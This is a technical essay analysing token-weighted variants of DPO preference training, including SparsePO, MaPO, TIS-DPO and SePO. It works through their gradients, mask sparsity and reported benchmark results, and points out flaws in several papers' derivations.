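The paper's next formula multiplies by c_t where it should divide. For a credit of 2, the two versions differ by a factor of four. The loss that *Se-DPO* minimises follows from beta_t = beta × c_t, so a large credit means a strong penalty, as in AttentionPO. The error affects the explanation but not the training algorithm, and the claim about movement can still be right for another reason.

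The two accounts describe different situations. Huang and colleagues' account of the penalty assumes a fixed reward. At the optimum, a token's log-ratio is its advantage divided by beta × w, so doubling the weight halves the log-ratio. In the three-answer example, the rewards of "19" and "18" after "24" differ by 2. The optimal policy writes "19" with probability 0.98 when the weight on this position is 0.5, 0.88 when it is 1, and 0.73 when it is 2.

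In preference training nobody fixes the reward of each token. The label constrains only the margin, and gradient descent divides the margin among the tokens. To see how, treat every log-ratio as a free parameter that starts at zero. At each step a_t changes by an amount proportional to w_t, upwards in the chosen response and downwards in the rejected one. The shifts therefore stay in proportion to the weights, and when the margin reaches M their size is

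    |a_t| = M × w_t / ( beta × Σ w² )

where the sum runs over the tokens of both responses. A token with twice the weight of its neighbour moves twice as far. Its implied reward, beta × w_t × a_t, is four times as large, because the weight enters it twice. This agrees with the formula for the optimum: four times the reward against twice the penalty gives twice the shift. The contradiction disappears once the reward is allowed to change with the weight.

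Both effects appear in repeated training on a single comparison, "24 19 end" against "24 18 end", with labels that favour the correct answer 88 per cent of the time. The margin settles at 2 whatever the weight on the answer. The gap between the two log-ratios initially grows four times as fast with a weight of 2 as with a weight of 0.5, but it stops at 1 instead of 4.

Ordinary preference training is closer to the gradient account. *Se-DPO* trains for one pass over about 60,000 pairs, and long responses to the same prompt rarely share a prefix for long, so few comparisons isolate a single position. Most of the credit then depends on how training divides each pair's margin. Huang and colleagues' account of a tighter constraint would better fit a setup that first fixes a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning with the weighted penalty.

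The exact proportionality holds only when the log-ratios can vary freely and the optimiser is plain gradient descent. In a real network, the push also contains the factor 1 − p, tokens share parameters, and the usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales the step for each parameter. A weight of 3 therefore probably makes the shift larger, but not necessarily three times as large.

### Ten tokens on each side

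The formula also shows how a mask changes the size of the shifts. If each response in a pair has 10 tokens, beta is 0.1 and training continues until the margin is 2, the shifts without a mask average 1 nat per token. A shift of 1 nat multiplies or divides a token's probability by 2.7.

| Weights | Σ w² | Shift of each kept token | Factor by which its probability changes | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
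| 1 on all 20 tokens | 20 | 1 nat | 2.7 | 20 nats |
| 1 on two tokens a side, 0 on the rest | 4 | 5 nats | 148 | 20 nats |
| 5 on two tokens a side, 0 on the rest | 100 | 1 nat | 2.7 | 4 nats |

With the plain mask, four tokens have to produce the margin that twenty produced before, so each moves five times as far. Rescaling the mask to an average weight of 1 brings each token's shift back to 1 nat. The policy then reaches the same margin with a fifth of the total movement and does not move the masked tokens, at least in this simplified setting.

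Some of the shifts in the table are impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. If every chosen token has a reference probability of 0.5, each can rise by at most 0.69 nats. With uniform weights, the chosen tokens can then contribute at most 6.9 of the 20 nats, so each rejected token has to fall by at least 1.3. The rescaled mask gives the same minimum fall. With the plain mask, the two chosen tokens contribute at most 1.4 nats, so each of the two rejected tokens has to fall by at least 9.3, which divides its probability by about 11,000. The plain mask can thus turn a preference for one response into extreme suppression of a few tokens in the other.

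The gate may stop training well before that. At the start, the margin grows at a rate proportional to Σ w². Compared with uniform weights, this is five times slower under the plain mask and five times faster under the rescaled mask, so the plain mask may end at a smaller margin after a fixed number of steps. AdamW reduces these differences in speed, but it does not change how far the tokens have to move for a given margin.

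### Normalising the weights

Multiplying all the weights by 5 has the same effect as multiplying beta by 5, so choosing the scale amounts to choosing beta. Saini and colleagues do not rescale their mask, which removes 55 per cent of the response tokens in one dataset. At the same beta and margin, the remaining tokens would have to move about 2.2 times as far from the reference model as under standard DPO. A comparison with DPO at a single value of beta therefore changes both which tokens count and how strongly the loss ties them to the reference model. Tuning beta separately for each method would remove most of this confusion.

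*Se-DPO* and AttentionPO normalise their weights to an average of 1 in each response. *Se-DPO* does so because its weights come from a trained network, which might otherwise reduce the loss trivially by shrinking them all towards zero. Shrinking them would lower the loss only for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, because zero weights give a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69. For pairs with a positive margin, the network could lower the loss by making every weight larger, which fixing the average also prevents.

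Uneven weights change how the margin is divided among tokens, even when the weights average 1. In Huang and colleagues' figures for chosen responses, the standard deviation of the weights is about 4.5 for a response of average length, so Σ w² is about 21 times as large as under uniform weights. If both responses had such weights, the top token, with its weight of 33, would move only about one and a half times as far as under standard DPO for the same margin. A token of weight 1 would move about a twentieth as far, so the main effect of the large weights is to reduce how far the other tokens move.

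Huang and colleagues also tested weights that add up to 1 instead of to the response's length, and raised beta from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate. This is equivalent to keeping the average weight at 1 and using a beta of 2 divided by the response length, which is 0.01 for a response of 200 tokens and 0.0025 for one of 800. With this change, the trained model's win rate fell from 52.1 to 44.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of an older GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark, the raw win rate fell from 58.3 to 55.7 per cent, but the length-corrected rate rose from 60.8 to 62.0. Huang and colleagues suggest that making the weights add up to 1 rewards the average token instead of the whole response. They tested only one model and one raised value of beta, so part of the fall may come from a poorly matched beta.

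### Masking also changes the gate

The weights enter the margin as well as the token terms, so they also change the gate. Saini and colleagues split the full margin into k, from the tokens the mask keeps, and h, from the tokens it removes. Standard DPO scales the pair's gradient by sigmoid(−k − h), and the masked loss scales it by sigmoid(−k).

If k is 1 and h is 2, masking raises the gate from 0.05 to 0.27, which makes the gradient on the kept tokens almost six times as large. If k is 1 and h is −2, masking lowers the gate from 0.73 to 0.27. Masking thus strengthens the update where the removed tokens already favoured the chosen response, and weakens it where they favoured the rejected one. Changing the probability of a masked comma or connective no longer lowers the loss, and a pair keeps contributing to the gradient until the kept tokens separate the two responses. If the mask removes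 every token of both responses, the gate stays at 0.5 but the pair has no direct gradient.

A gain from masking could come from the choice of tokens or from the new gate. One way to separate them would be to apply the mask only to the token gradients and compute the gate from the full margin.

### Masked tokens still change

A weight of zero removes a token's own term from the loss, but the model still conditions on that token when it predicts later ones, and the softmax still assigns it a probability along with the rest of the vocabulary. If "so" gets a weight of zero in "6 × 4 = 24, so 18", the policy still learns to avoid "18" after "24, so".

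The probability of "so" can change too, because the update for "18" alters parameters that the model also uses to predict "so". When training lowers the logit of a rejected token, it raises the logits of all other tokens at that position, including words that the mask always removes. A common word that is a likely alternative to a rejected token can therefore gain probability even though its own weight is always zero.

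Changes in the probability of masked tokens affect neither the margin nor the gate. Under standard DPO, a fall in the probability of a harmless word in the chosen response reduces the margin, and the next update pushes the probability back up. If the word is masked, its probability can drift without any direct correction. The weighted KL terms in *SparsePO* can supply that correction, because Christopoulou and colleagues also allow separate masks for the log-ratios and the KL terms. A token can then have no weight in the log-ratios but still have weight in the KL terms. This separates two effects that a single weight combines, changing a token's probability and keeping it near the reference model, but their derivation uses only one mask and so does not cover this version.

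## Learning the mask during training

SparsePO learns the token weights during training. It adds a small network that takes the reference model's hidden states, the lists of numbers a language model computes for each token in each layer, and outputs a weight for every token of both responses. The same loss trains this network and the policy, so the method needs no labels for single tokens and no second trained model.

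Christopoulou and colleagues released SparsePO in October 2024, and the mask measurements below come from that version. A revised version appeared in *Findings of EMNLP* in November 2025, and its abstract no longer lists code generation among the experiments.

### Two masks in one loss

SparsePO has a reward mask w_t, which multiplies the log-ratios, and a divergence mask v_t, which multiplies the token-level KL divergences. Write D_t for KL(π || π_ref) at position t. With M as the weighted margin, the printed loss is

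    −log sigmoid( M − δ )

    δ = beta × ( Σ_t v_t D_t over the chosen response − Σ_t v_t D_t over the rejected response )

These signs are the reverse of what the derivation should give. With them, drift from the reference model along the chosen response raises the loss, and drift along the rejected response lowers it.

The two masks can be shared, so that w_t = v_t, or independent. With a shared mask, the same weight determines how much a token counts towards the preference and how strongly it is kept near the reference model. Christopoulou and colleagues start from this idea. They expect that only a few important tokens need to stay near the reference model, and hope that leaving the rest free will produce more varied text.

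### MaPO: weights from activations

The simpler variant, MaPO, computes its masks from the reference model's activations, without training them. It averages the output of each feed-forward layer, attention layer and residual connection over its dimensions, which gives one number per token for each component. It then standardises each component's numbers over the response by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's weight is the average of its standardised numbers over all components, and it serves as both masks. Since the reference model is frozen, this weight stays the same throughout training.

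The printed formula must be incomplete. Standardised values average zero over a response, and so does any average of them, so each response's weights would sum to zero and some would be negative. A negative weight would make training lower the probability of a token in the chosen response. Christopoulou and colleagues require masks to lie between 0 and 1, so their code presumably clips or rescales the values in a step the formula leaves out.

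MaPO also gives a response the same weights whether annotators chose it or rejected it, and a high average activation is at best indirectly related to what they liked about it. The weights could help only if preference-relevant words generally tend to produce large activations.

### SparsePO: one vector per layer

The learned variant has a vector and a bias for each layer of the reference model. At each layer it multiplies the token's hidden state by the vector, adds the bias and applies a ReLU. A merging vector then combines the results from all layers into a weighted sum, and a second ReLU gives the final weight:

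    layer score = ReLU( hidden state · layer vector + layer bias )
    w_t = ReLU( Σ over layers of merging weight × layer score )

For a model with two layers and merging weights of 0.5 and −0.3, a token with layer scores of 0.4 and 0 gets a weight of 0.20. A token with scores of 0.1 and 0.6 has a weighted sum of −0.13, which the second ReLU turns into a weight of zero. Weights are zero either because the sum is negative, as here, or because all the layer scores are zero. The loss contains no target for how many tokens to keep.

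GPT-2 Large has 36 layers with 1,280 numbers in each hidden state, so one mask needs about 46,000 parameters, compared with 774 million in the policy. In a small test, Christopoulou and colleagues found that using all layers gave a better average benchmark score than using only the last, and that a second feed-forward layer in the mask did not help.

The mask is defined to stay below 1, but the ReLU has no upper limit, so the formula does not enforce this. The ReLU's slope is also zero wherever its output is zero, so a token whose weight reaches zero no longer contributes to the network's gradient. The token can regain a weight only if the updates for other tokens change the shared vectors enough.

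Developers discard the mask after training. The finished policy generates text from its own next-token probabilities like any other language model, with no extra computation. But any reduction in the loss that came from the mask alone also disappears, because only the changes to the policy remain.

### Whether the weight depends on the current token

The derivation of SparsePO holds only if a token's weight depends on the text before the token and not on the token itself. The formula in Christopoulou et al. seems to break this condition, because it computes the weight of y_t from a hidden state labelled as the state of y_t, which in a standard language model is computed with that token as input. The notation could be loose, and the code could shift the states by one position.

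A mask that depends only on the prefix can learn how much the choice at each position matters, but it gives every possible token at that position the same weight. After "6 × 4 = 24, so", for example, it weights "18" and "19" equally, though it can weight this position more heavily than the one where the model wrote "so". A mask that also depends on the current token can single out particular words wherever they occur, such as "weak" in a film review, which may work better in practice.

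### The gradient that the mask receives

Christopoulou and colleagues do not analyse how the loss changes the mask, but the answer follows from the formula. The derivative of M with respect to w_t is beta × a_t for a chosen token and −beta × a_t for a rejected one. A gradient step therefore changes a positive weight in proportion to

    chosen token:    + beta × gate × a_t
    rejected token:  − beta × gate × a_t

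where the gate is now sigmoid(−M + δ). There are four cases:

| Token | Log-ratio | Weight | Consequence for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Positive | Grows | A stronger push in the direction it has already moved |
| Chosen | Negative | Shrinks | A weaker push to restore the lost probability |
| Rejected | Negative | Grows | A stronger push in the direction it has already moved |
| Rejected | Positive | Shrinks | A weaker push to reverse the gain |

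The mask thus strengthens changes that agree with the label and hides those that disagree with it. The second effect is more worrying. Suppose that, in the earlier arithmetic example, training on other pairs has lowered the probability of the correct answer "19" in the chosen response from 0.70 to 0.42, while the opening "24" has risen from 0.30 to 0.36. Their log-ratios are −0.51 and 0.18. Standard DPO now pushes "19" back up harder than before, since 2(1 − p) has risen from 0.60 to 1.16. SparsePO instead lowers the weight on "19". If that weight reaches zero, the pair still pushes up "24" but no longer pushes up "19", and the chosen response's contribution to the margin improves from −0.033 to 0.018 with beta at 0.1, although the policy is no better at the sum.

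The probability of the whole chosen response can fall during preference training even as the margin improves, an effect called likelihood displacement. Under standard DPO, the tokens that lose probability lower the margin, but a learned mask can exclude them.

The same mechanism can also assign credit correctly. Suppose many other pairs have taught the policy to write "24" after "6 × 4 =". This token then has a positive log-ratio in the rejected response "6 × 4 = 24, so 18", so the mask lowers its weight and the pair stops penalising a correct step. If a chosen response contains a mistake that other pairs have taught the policy to avoid, the mask can also keep this pair from rewarding it. The mask therefore amplifies what the policy has learnt elsewhere, which is helpful only where the policy is right and harmful otherwise.

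A single preference pair provides almost no information about which tokens the mask should favour. In a simplified model without the KL terms, every log-ratio and every weight is a free parameter, with the log-ratios starting at zero and the weights starting above zero. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to the size of its token's log-ratio, and each log-ratio moves at a rate proportional to its weight, with the same factor for every token in the pair. All the weights therefore grow by the same factor, so a token that starts with four times the weight of another still has four times its weight at the end. With 10 tokens on each side, starting weights of 1, beta at 0.1 and equal learning rates, every weight is 1.27 when the margin reaches 2, and every log-ratio has shifted by 0.79 nats, compared with 1 nat if the weights were fixed at 1.

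Any selection must therefore come from what this simple setting leaves out. One useful source is that the layer vectors are shared across the whole dataset, so a feature of the hidden states gains weight if the tokens that have it move consistently in the direction of their labels. Connectives that appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses should gain little. Another source has less to do with preferences. If a chosen token has a reference probability of 0.97, its log-probability can rise by only 0.03 nats, however important the token is, so it can hardly increase its own weight, while an uncertain token can move much further. The learned mask may therefore partly reflect how surprising a token is, as DPO's own gradients do.

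### The gradient for the divergence mask

A KL divergence is never negative, so the sign of the divergence mask's gradient depends only on the side of the pair. With the printed loss, v_t changes in proportion to

    chosen token:    − beta × gate × D_t
    rejected token:  + beta × gate × D_t

On the chosen side, where D_t acts as a penalty, its weight shrinks fastest at the positions where the policy has drifted furthest, so the mask weakens the penalty where it is most needed. On the rejected side, where drift lowers the loss, the weight grows fastest where drift is greatest. If the signs of the KL terms were reversed to match the derivation, the two sides would swap roles, but the mask would still weaken the penalty and strengthen the incentive to drift.

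One network computes the weights for both the chosen and rejected responses, so these pushes partly cancel, and the result depends on which of the two responses the policy drifts along more. Unlike *Se-DPO* and AttentionPO, SparsePO also doesn't fix the average weight. Its experiments on dialogue and summaries use weight decay, which pulls the mask's parameters towards zero. This limits growth on the rejected side but doesn't preserve the penalty on the chosen side.

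With a shared mask, the two gradients add. A chosen token's weight then changes in proportion to a_t − D_t, and a rejected token's in proportion to D_t − a_t. Since D_t is the average log-ratio of the tokens the policy would write at that position, a_t − D_t is the token's advantage over that average. The shared mask is therefore stricter for chosen tokens, which gain weight only if the policy has raised them by more than it raised its own typical choice. For example, a chosen token with a log-ratio of 0.2 gains weight under an independent reward mask but loses weight under a shared mask if D_t is 0.3.

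### Why separate networks overfit

Christopoulou and colleagues first trained two networks per layer, one for chosen responses and one for rejected ones. These overfitted, so they switched to a single vector per layer. They do not explain the overfitting. A possible reason, judging from the loss, is that each network handled only chosen or only rejected responses, so the two could lower the loss by treating the responses differently without learning which tokens matter.

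When both responses open with the same words, those words have identical contexts, so their log-ratios and hidden states are the same on both sides. A single network gives both copies the same weights, and their terms cancel in the margin. Two networks, one for each response, can give the words a weight of 2 in the chosen response and 0 in the rejected one. If the log-ratios are positive, this raises the margin even though the policy assigns both copies the same probabilities.

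The divergence mask can lower the loss even more easily. Suppose the token-level divergences add up to 10 nats over each response. A single network that weights all positions equally adds nothing to M − δ, because the two sums cancel. But if separate networks set the weight to 0 on the chosen side and 2 on the rejected side, they add 0.1 × 2 × 10 = 2 when beta is 0.1. That alone reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.13 for a pair that the policy can't tell apart.

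Using a single network prevents this for identical text, but only makes it harder for text that differs. A linear function of the hidden states can probably separate positive film reviews from negative ones quite well. The network could then do part of the classification itself by giving the KL terms low weights in positive reviews and high weights in negative ones. Pairs that the mask has already separated have a smaller gate, so the policy learns less from them, and the mask no longer helps the policy once training ends.

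### Sparsity on film reviews

The most detailed measurements come from a task in which GPT-2 Large learns to write positive continuations of film reviews. Christopoulou and colleagues started with a version fine-tuned on IMDB reviews and gave it the first five to eight tokens of a review. The model wrote two continuations, and the one a sentiment classifier rated more positive became the chosen response. Training ran for three epochs with independent masks.

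In chosen responses, the sparsity of the reward mask started at about 80 per cent, rose slightly and then fell steadily, in some runs to 20 per cent. Beta controlled how far it fell. At low values of beta, the reward mask stayed sparse while the divergence mask had few zeros, so the KL terms dominated the loss. Mid-range values gave more balanced masks, and high values made both masks so sparse that the policy learnt much less.

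Christopoulou and colleagues suggest that the reward mask first identifies the tokens most informative about sentiment and then gradually adds others. The first part of this account is hard to reconcile with the gradient, because the policy equals the reference model before the first update. Every a_t and D_t is then zero, so the mask receives no gradient. If the first measurement comes from the first few steps, the 80 per cent of tokens dropped must reflect the network's initial values and the reference model's hidden states. The policy's first updates then go through the 20 per cent of tokens that this untrained mask happens to keep. Those tokens acquire log-ratios first, so their weights are also the first to grow.

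The later fall in sparsity could also happen without the mask learning anything about sentiment. A layer's bias affects every token with a positive score in that layer, so its gradient adds up those tokens' log-ratios in the chosen response and subtracts those in the rejected response. When training works, the result is positive for most pairs. The bias then moves in the direction that raises the weights, and tokens that had zero weight start to contribute to the loss. Sparsity would fall in this way for almost any labels the policy fits. Training on randomly swapped labels would test this. If the policy memorised them and sparsity fell by the same amount, the curve would show little about which tokens matter.

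The mask's gradient is proportional to beta × gate × a_t, which helps explain the effect of beta. A small beta keeps the gradient small, while with a large beta, small log-ratios already give a large margin, so the gate closes before the weights have moved much. The weights should therefore change most at intermediate values of beta. AdamW weakens this effect by rescaling the steps, so the explanation is only partial.

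Christopoulou and colleagues found that at higher values of beta, the divergence mask had more zeros and the token-level KL divergence was lower. They interpret this as the mask restricting the number of tokens that can diverge. But a zero in this mask removes the KL term at that position, and they introduced the mask so that such tokens could move away from the reference model. The lower divergence more likely comes from beta itself, since smaller log-ratios give the same margin when beta is larger.

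### Dialogue, summaries and code

Across their four tasks, Christopoulou and colleagues found different amounts of sparsity:

| Task | Model | Reported sparsity | Regularisation of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 Large | From about 80% down to as little as 20% | None reported |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Pythia 1.4B | 60–80% worked best | Weight decay 0.01, L1 term 0.001 |
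| Reddit summaries | GPT-J 6B | 20–40% worked best | Weight decay 0.01 |
| Python programs | StarCoder-1B | 20–40% worked best | None reported |

They relate these levels to the nature of each preference. A single toxic term can make a reply unacceptable, so a few tokens may decide a comparison of dialogues. A program works only if its signature, indentation and return values are all correct, so many tokens matter. Summary quality also depends on many tokens. This explanation is plausible, and if it holds, no single level of sparsity would suit every preference dataset.

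However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Each row uses a different model, with different hidden states, and the regularisation differs too. Only the dialogue experiment reports an L1 term, which normally penalises the absolute size of the mask values and so pushes them towards zero. The greater sparsity there may come partly from this penalty rather than from toxic words. Training one model on all four datasets, with the same regularisation and several random starting points, would give a better comparison.

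Training may have barely changed the mask in the code experiment. Christopoulou and colleagues sampled programs from StarCoder-1B and kept 183 problems with at least two programs that passed all their tests and one that failed. Reward masks were much less sparse than on film reviews and divergence masks were sparser, but the sparsity of each varied by only about 4 to 6 percentage points during training.

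Training used one pair per problem in each of 30 epochs and 32 pairs per update, so it took about 170 steps. AdamW typically changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. At the learning rate of 0.0000005, a parameter would have moved by less than 0.0001 in total. Unless the mask had its own, higher learning rate, which the paper does not mention, its vectors would have ended close to their initial values. Many small changes in the same direction can still add up, as they do in the policy. But the near-constant sparsity is consistent with a mask that mostly reflects its initial values, so it is only weak evidence that the network identified most code tokens as important.

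### Reward against divergence

Masks change the effective strength of beta, so comparing methods at a single value can mislead. For the film reviews, Christopoulou and colleagues therefore trained each method at 17 values of beta, from 0.01 to 20. Every 100 steps, they generated one continuation for each test prompt and recorded the average classifier score, which serves as the true reward, and the average KL divergence of whole responses from the reference model. A method's frontier consists of the best rewards it achieves at each level of divergence.

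MaPO had the best trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference model when divergence was moderate. Its rewards were higher than DPO's and about the same as those of TDPO1 and SimPO, a method that drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities. DPOP, which adds a penalty when the chosen response loses probability, kept the policy closest to the reference model but got lower rewards. TDPO2 diverged slightly more than TDPO1 without getting higher rewards.

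SparsePO covered a much wider range of divergence, and more of its runs ended far from the reference model than any other method's. With independent masks it reached MaPO's rewards, and with a shared mask it earned slightly less over a different range of divergence. Christopoulou and colleagues consider the wider range an advantage, because the policy can move further with little or no loss of reward and may write more varied text. On the frontier, though, extra divergence without extra reward is a disadvantage. One would also expect extra divergence from a mask that weakens the KL penalty where the policy drifts most, and from unnormalised weights that make the kept tokens move further for the same margin.

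MaPO's fixed weights did at least as well as the trained ones on this task, so the frontier supports weighting tokens more than learning the weights. A separate ablation is also ambiguous. Random weights between 0 and 1 had a lower average benchmark score than the learned mask but a higher one than a learned mask of only zeros and ones. The random weights did not depend on the text, whereas even an untrained mask network gives similar weights to similar hidden states. A closer control would freeze the mask network at its initial values and train only the policy, so that any remaining difference would come from learning the mask.

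## Weights estimated with a second model

SparsePO learns its mask from the same policy whose training the mask controls, so errors in one can reinforce errors in the other. Another approach computes each token's weight from the difference between the probabilities that two models assign to it. In most versions both models stay fixed while the policy trains, so the weights cannot adapt to the policy's errors.

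Suppose one model tends to give safe answers and another tends to give harmful ones. After the same text, both give "the" about the same probability, but they disagree about "unethical". The gap between them at token t,

    g_t = log π+(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π−(y_t | x, y_<t)

then serves as an estimate of the token's reward. The theory behind DPO supports this directly in one case. If π+ is a DPO-trained model and π− is its reference model, the gap is that model's token log-ratio, which is proportional to the token's optimal advantage under whatever reward the model has fitted. For other pairs of models the interpretation is an analogy.

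In TIS-DPO, Liu and colleagues use the gap to weight every token. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced SePO, which uses the gap to choose which tokens to train on, in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*. *TGDPO* and *TLRS-DPO* start from log-ratios to the reference model.

| Method | π+ | π− | Use of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | Model that favours chosen responses | Model that favours rejected responses | Weights each log-ratio |
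| SePO | DPO-trained "oracle", often small | The oracle's starting model | Selects a share of the tokens |
| TGDPO | Model already trained with DPO | Reference model | Multiplies beta at each token |
| TLRS-DPO | The policy during training | Reference model | Adds a penalty on rejected tokens |

### TIS-DPO: weights from two opposed models

TIS-DPO computes a token's weight as

    w_t = k × exp( mu × clamp(g_t, L, U) )

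The clamp replaces gaps below L with L and gaps above U with U. Liu and colleagues set k to 1, L to −0.5 and U to 1.5. As a token's estimated reward rises, its weight rises in chosen responses, where mu is 1, and falls in rejected responses, where mu is −1. Training therefore gives the most weight to tokens with the highest estimated reward in the chosen response and the lowest in the rejected one.

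Here are the weights for three tokens from the earlier arithmetic example, with invented probabilities for the two models:

| Token | π+ | π− | Gap | Clamped gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "19" in the chosen response | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| "24" in the rejected response | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| "18" in the rejected response | 0.04 | 0.40 | −2.30 | −0.50 | 1.65 |

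The weights are in the right order, with the wrong answer "18" getting twice the weight of the correct step "24". But the clamp makes the correction small. If the other six rejected tokens have a weight of 1, the share of the total push on "18" rises from 32 to 44 per cent. Without the clamp, "18" would have a weight of 10 and get 83 per cent of the push.

The clamp also treats the two responses differently. Chosen tokens can have weights from 0.61 to 4.48, but rejected tokens only from 0.22 to 1.65, so a very good chosen token can count almost three times as much as a very bad rejected one. Liu and colleagues do not discuss this asymmetry. Widening the bounds to L = −4 and U = 8 lowered the share of safe answers in their main test from 96.7 to 91.8 per cent, probably because a few badly estimated gaps then produced enormous weights.

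### Three ways to build the opposed models

The construction that needs the least compute uses one model with two prompts, one telling it to be a harmless assistant and the other a harmful one. The gap is then between a token's probabilities under the two prompts. This needs no training, but someone has to describe the preference in words. Liu and colleagues did not try it on summaries, where they found opposing prompts hard to write.

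The second construction fine-tunes one copy of the model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. The third trains one copy with DPO on the original pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. Comparing the two DPO-trained copies cancels any drop they share, which comparing a single DPO model with its reference would not do.

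Liu and colleagues estimate that the trained versions need about three times the computation of standard DPO, with one epoch for each opposed model and one for the policy. Their settings for the fine-tuned version list three epochs for each opposed model, so that version may need more. To check whether computation alone explained the gain, they also trained DPO for three epochs. DPO's share of safe answers rose from 74.4 to 79.8 per cent, below the 96.7 per cent of TIS-DPO with DPO-trained models.

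### The ideal dataset

The derivation of TIS-DPO starts from an imaginary dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward R* after every prefix. No token would then deserve more attention than another. Among the datasets with this property, Liu and colleagues look for the one closest to the real data in KL divergence. It divides the probability of each token in the real data by

    w = k × exp( mu × r )

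where r is the token's reward. Since nobody can collect the ideal dataset, they use importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another by reweighting them.

The reweighting has to count a sample from the real data 1/w times, rather than w times as one might expect, so good tokens in the chosen response count less in the objective. The factor w enters the loss only when Liu and colleagues solve for the reward in terms of the optimal policy. The derivation thus again treats a large weight as a stronger constraint on the token, although in training it mostly makes the token's probability change more.

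The signs of mu can also make the expected reward equal in the two ideal datasets, although Liu and colleagues require it to be higher on the chosen side. Suppose that after "24 − 5 =" the chosen responses continue with "19" 88 per cent of the time and the rejected ones 12 per cent of the time, and otherwise with "18". Let the rewards be 1 for "19" and −1 for "18". If mu is 1 for the chosen data and −1 for the rejected data, "19" appears half the time in both ideal datasets, so the expected reward is zero in each. A constant mu also does not equalise expected rewards across prefixes, because each prefix would need its own value.

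Their motivation for equal rewards is a bound on the probability that the chosen response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one, which they call data noise. If both responses have n tokens, each token's reward can vary over a range of width c, and the expected averages differ by Δ, the bound becomes

    P(noise) ≤ exp( −n × Δ² / c² )

For n = 100, c = 1 and Δ = 0.2, the bound is 0.018. Doubling the range or halving the difference raises it to 0.37. The bound therefore rises with the range of token rewards and falls with the difference between the averages. The paper's main text reverses the second relation, claiming that a greater difference in average rewards means more noise, but the appendix states it correctly.

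Even in its correct form, the theorem gives little support to the weights. The inequality behind it assumes that token rewards are independent, which is unrealistic within a response. It also concerns errors in the labels, which reweighting tokens in the loss does not correct. In the example above, the difference in averages that keeps the bound low disappears in the ideal datasets.

### Tests of the TIS-DPO weights

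The experiments support the weights better than the derivation does. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the answers:

| Weights in TIS-DPO | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|
| From DPO-trained models | 96.7% |
| From fine-tuned models | 89.6% |
| From opposing prompts | 75.9% |
| Equal | 74.9% |
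| Random | 21% |

The best version still reached 95.3 per cent without the KL terms, so nearly all the gain comes from the weighted log-ratios. Equal weights did about as well as standard DPO, which makes them a useful control.

The random weights are a poor control. Liu and colleagues describe them as random numbers between L and U (−0.5 and 1.5). If they drew them uniformly, a quarter of the weights were negative and pushed tokens in the wrong direction. Estimated weights are never negative, so the fall to 21 per cent does not necessarily mean that random positive weights do harm. Liu and colleagues did not test reversed weights.

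The paper attributes the weak result for prompts to the data, because the responses differed from what the model itself would write. When the model generated both responses using the same opposing prompts, the prompt-based weights raised the share of safe answers from 49.8 per cent under DPO to 68.3 per cent. Weights from DPO-trained models raised it further, to 81.3 per cent.

As an outside check, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 which words made a response harmless. On average, these words ranked at the 88th percentile of their response when the weights came from DPO-trained models, compared with the 78th for fine-tuned models and the 69th for prompts. The safety results follow the same order. The check is good evidence that the gap identifies relevant words in safety data, where words such as "unethical" stand out, but weaker evidence that it does so for arithmetic or style.

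In long responses, the weights also rise with position on both the chosen and the rejected side, a bias that the theory does not predict. If the gap measured advantages, most of the credit should go to the tokens that settle the outcome, such as the opening of a refusal, and little to the sentences that follow. Liu and colleagues multiplied the weight at position N by 0.995 to the power N − 1, which halves it after about 140 tokens. The share of safe answers rose to 97.9 per cent, so the bias seems to do little harm here.

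### SePO: training on a selected share of tokens

SePO uses the gap to decide whether to train on each token. Yang and colleagues were partly motivated by token rewards that GPT-4 assigned to 1,000 samples from each of two datasets. In chosen responses to general instructions, the top 35.6 per cent of tokens accounted for 80 per cent of the total reward.

The method starts with a base model fine-tuned on ordinary dialogues. DPO on preference pairs turns it into the oracle, and the score of each token is its log-probability under the oracle minus that under the base model. In the chosen response SePO keeps the k per cent of tokens with the highest scores, and in the rejected response the k per cent with the lowest. The policy then minimises

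    −log sigmoid( gamma × [ mean log π over kept chosen tokens − mean log π over kept rejected tokens ] )

where gamma is a scaling constant. This loss differs from weighted DPO in more than the mask. Like SimPO, it has no reference model and averages over tokens.

The main experiments keep 30 per cent of the tokens. Yang and colleagues also tried all 25 combinations of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent for the two responses. For LLaMA2-Chat-7B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.4 to 14.8 per cent as both shares grew from 10 to 50 per cent. It then stayed at about 14.7, so including more tokens neither helped nor hurt. With most tokens included, SePO's loss resembles SimPO's without its target margin. SimPO reached 13.6 per cent and DPO 7.8, so much of SePO's lead over DPO may come from the change of loss.

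Token selection mattered more for rejected responses than for chosen ones. With TinyLLaMA, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using 90 per cent of the tokens in rejected responses instead of 10 per cent lowered the win rate at four of the five shares tested for chosen responses. This fits the concern that standard DPO penalises the harmless parts of rejected responses.

### How small the oracle can be

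An oracle only has to rank tokens, so it can be weaker than the policy it guides. Yang and colleagues trained oracles from the Pythia family on the same data and used them to select tokens for Pythia-6.9B:

| Oracle | Length-corrected win rate of the 6.9B policy |
|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | About 5.7% |
| 410 million parameters | 13.0% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | About 14.8% |

The untrained policy had a win rate of 5.0 per cent and the DPO-trained one 12.8 per cent. An oracle about one-seventeenth of the policy's size therefore matched DPO, while the smallest oracle barely improved on the untrained policy. Small oracles gave most tokens similar scores, while larger ones gave a minority of tokens extreme scores. The oracle and the policy must also share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that each score corresponds to a token in the policy's text.

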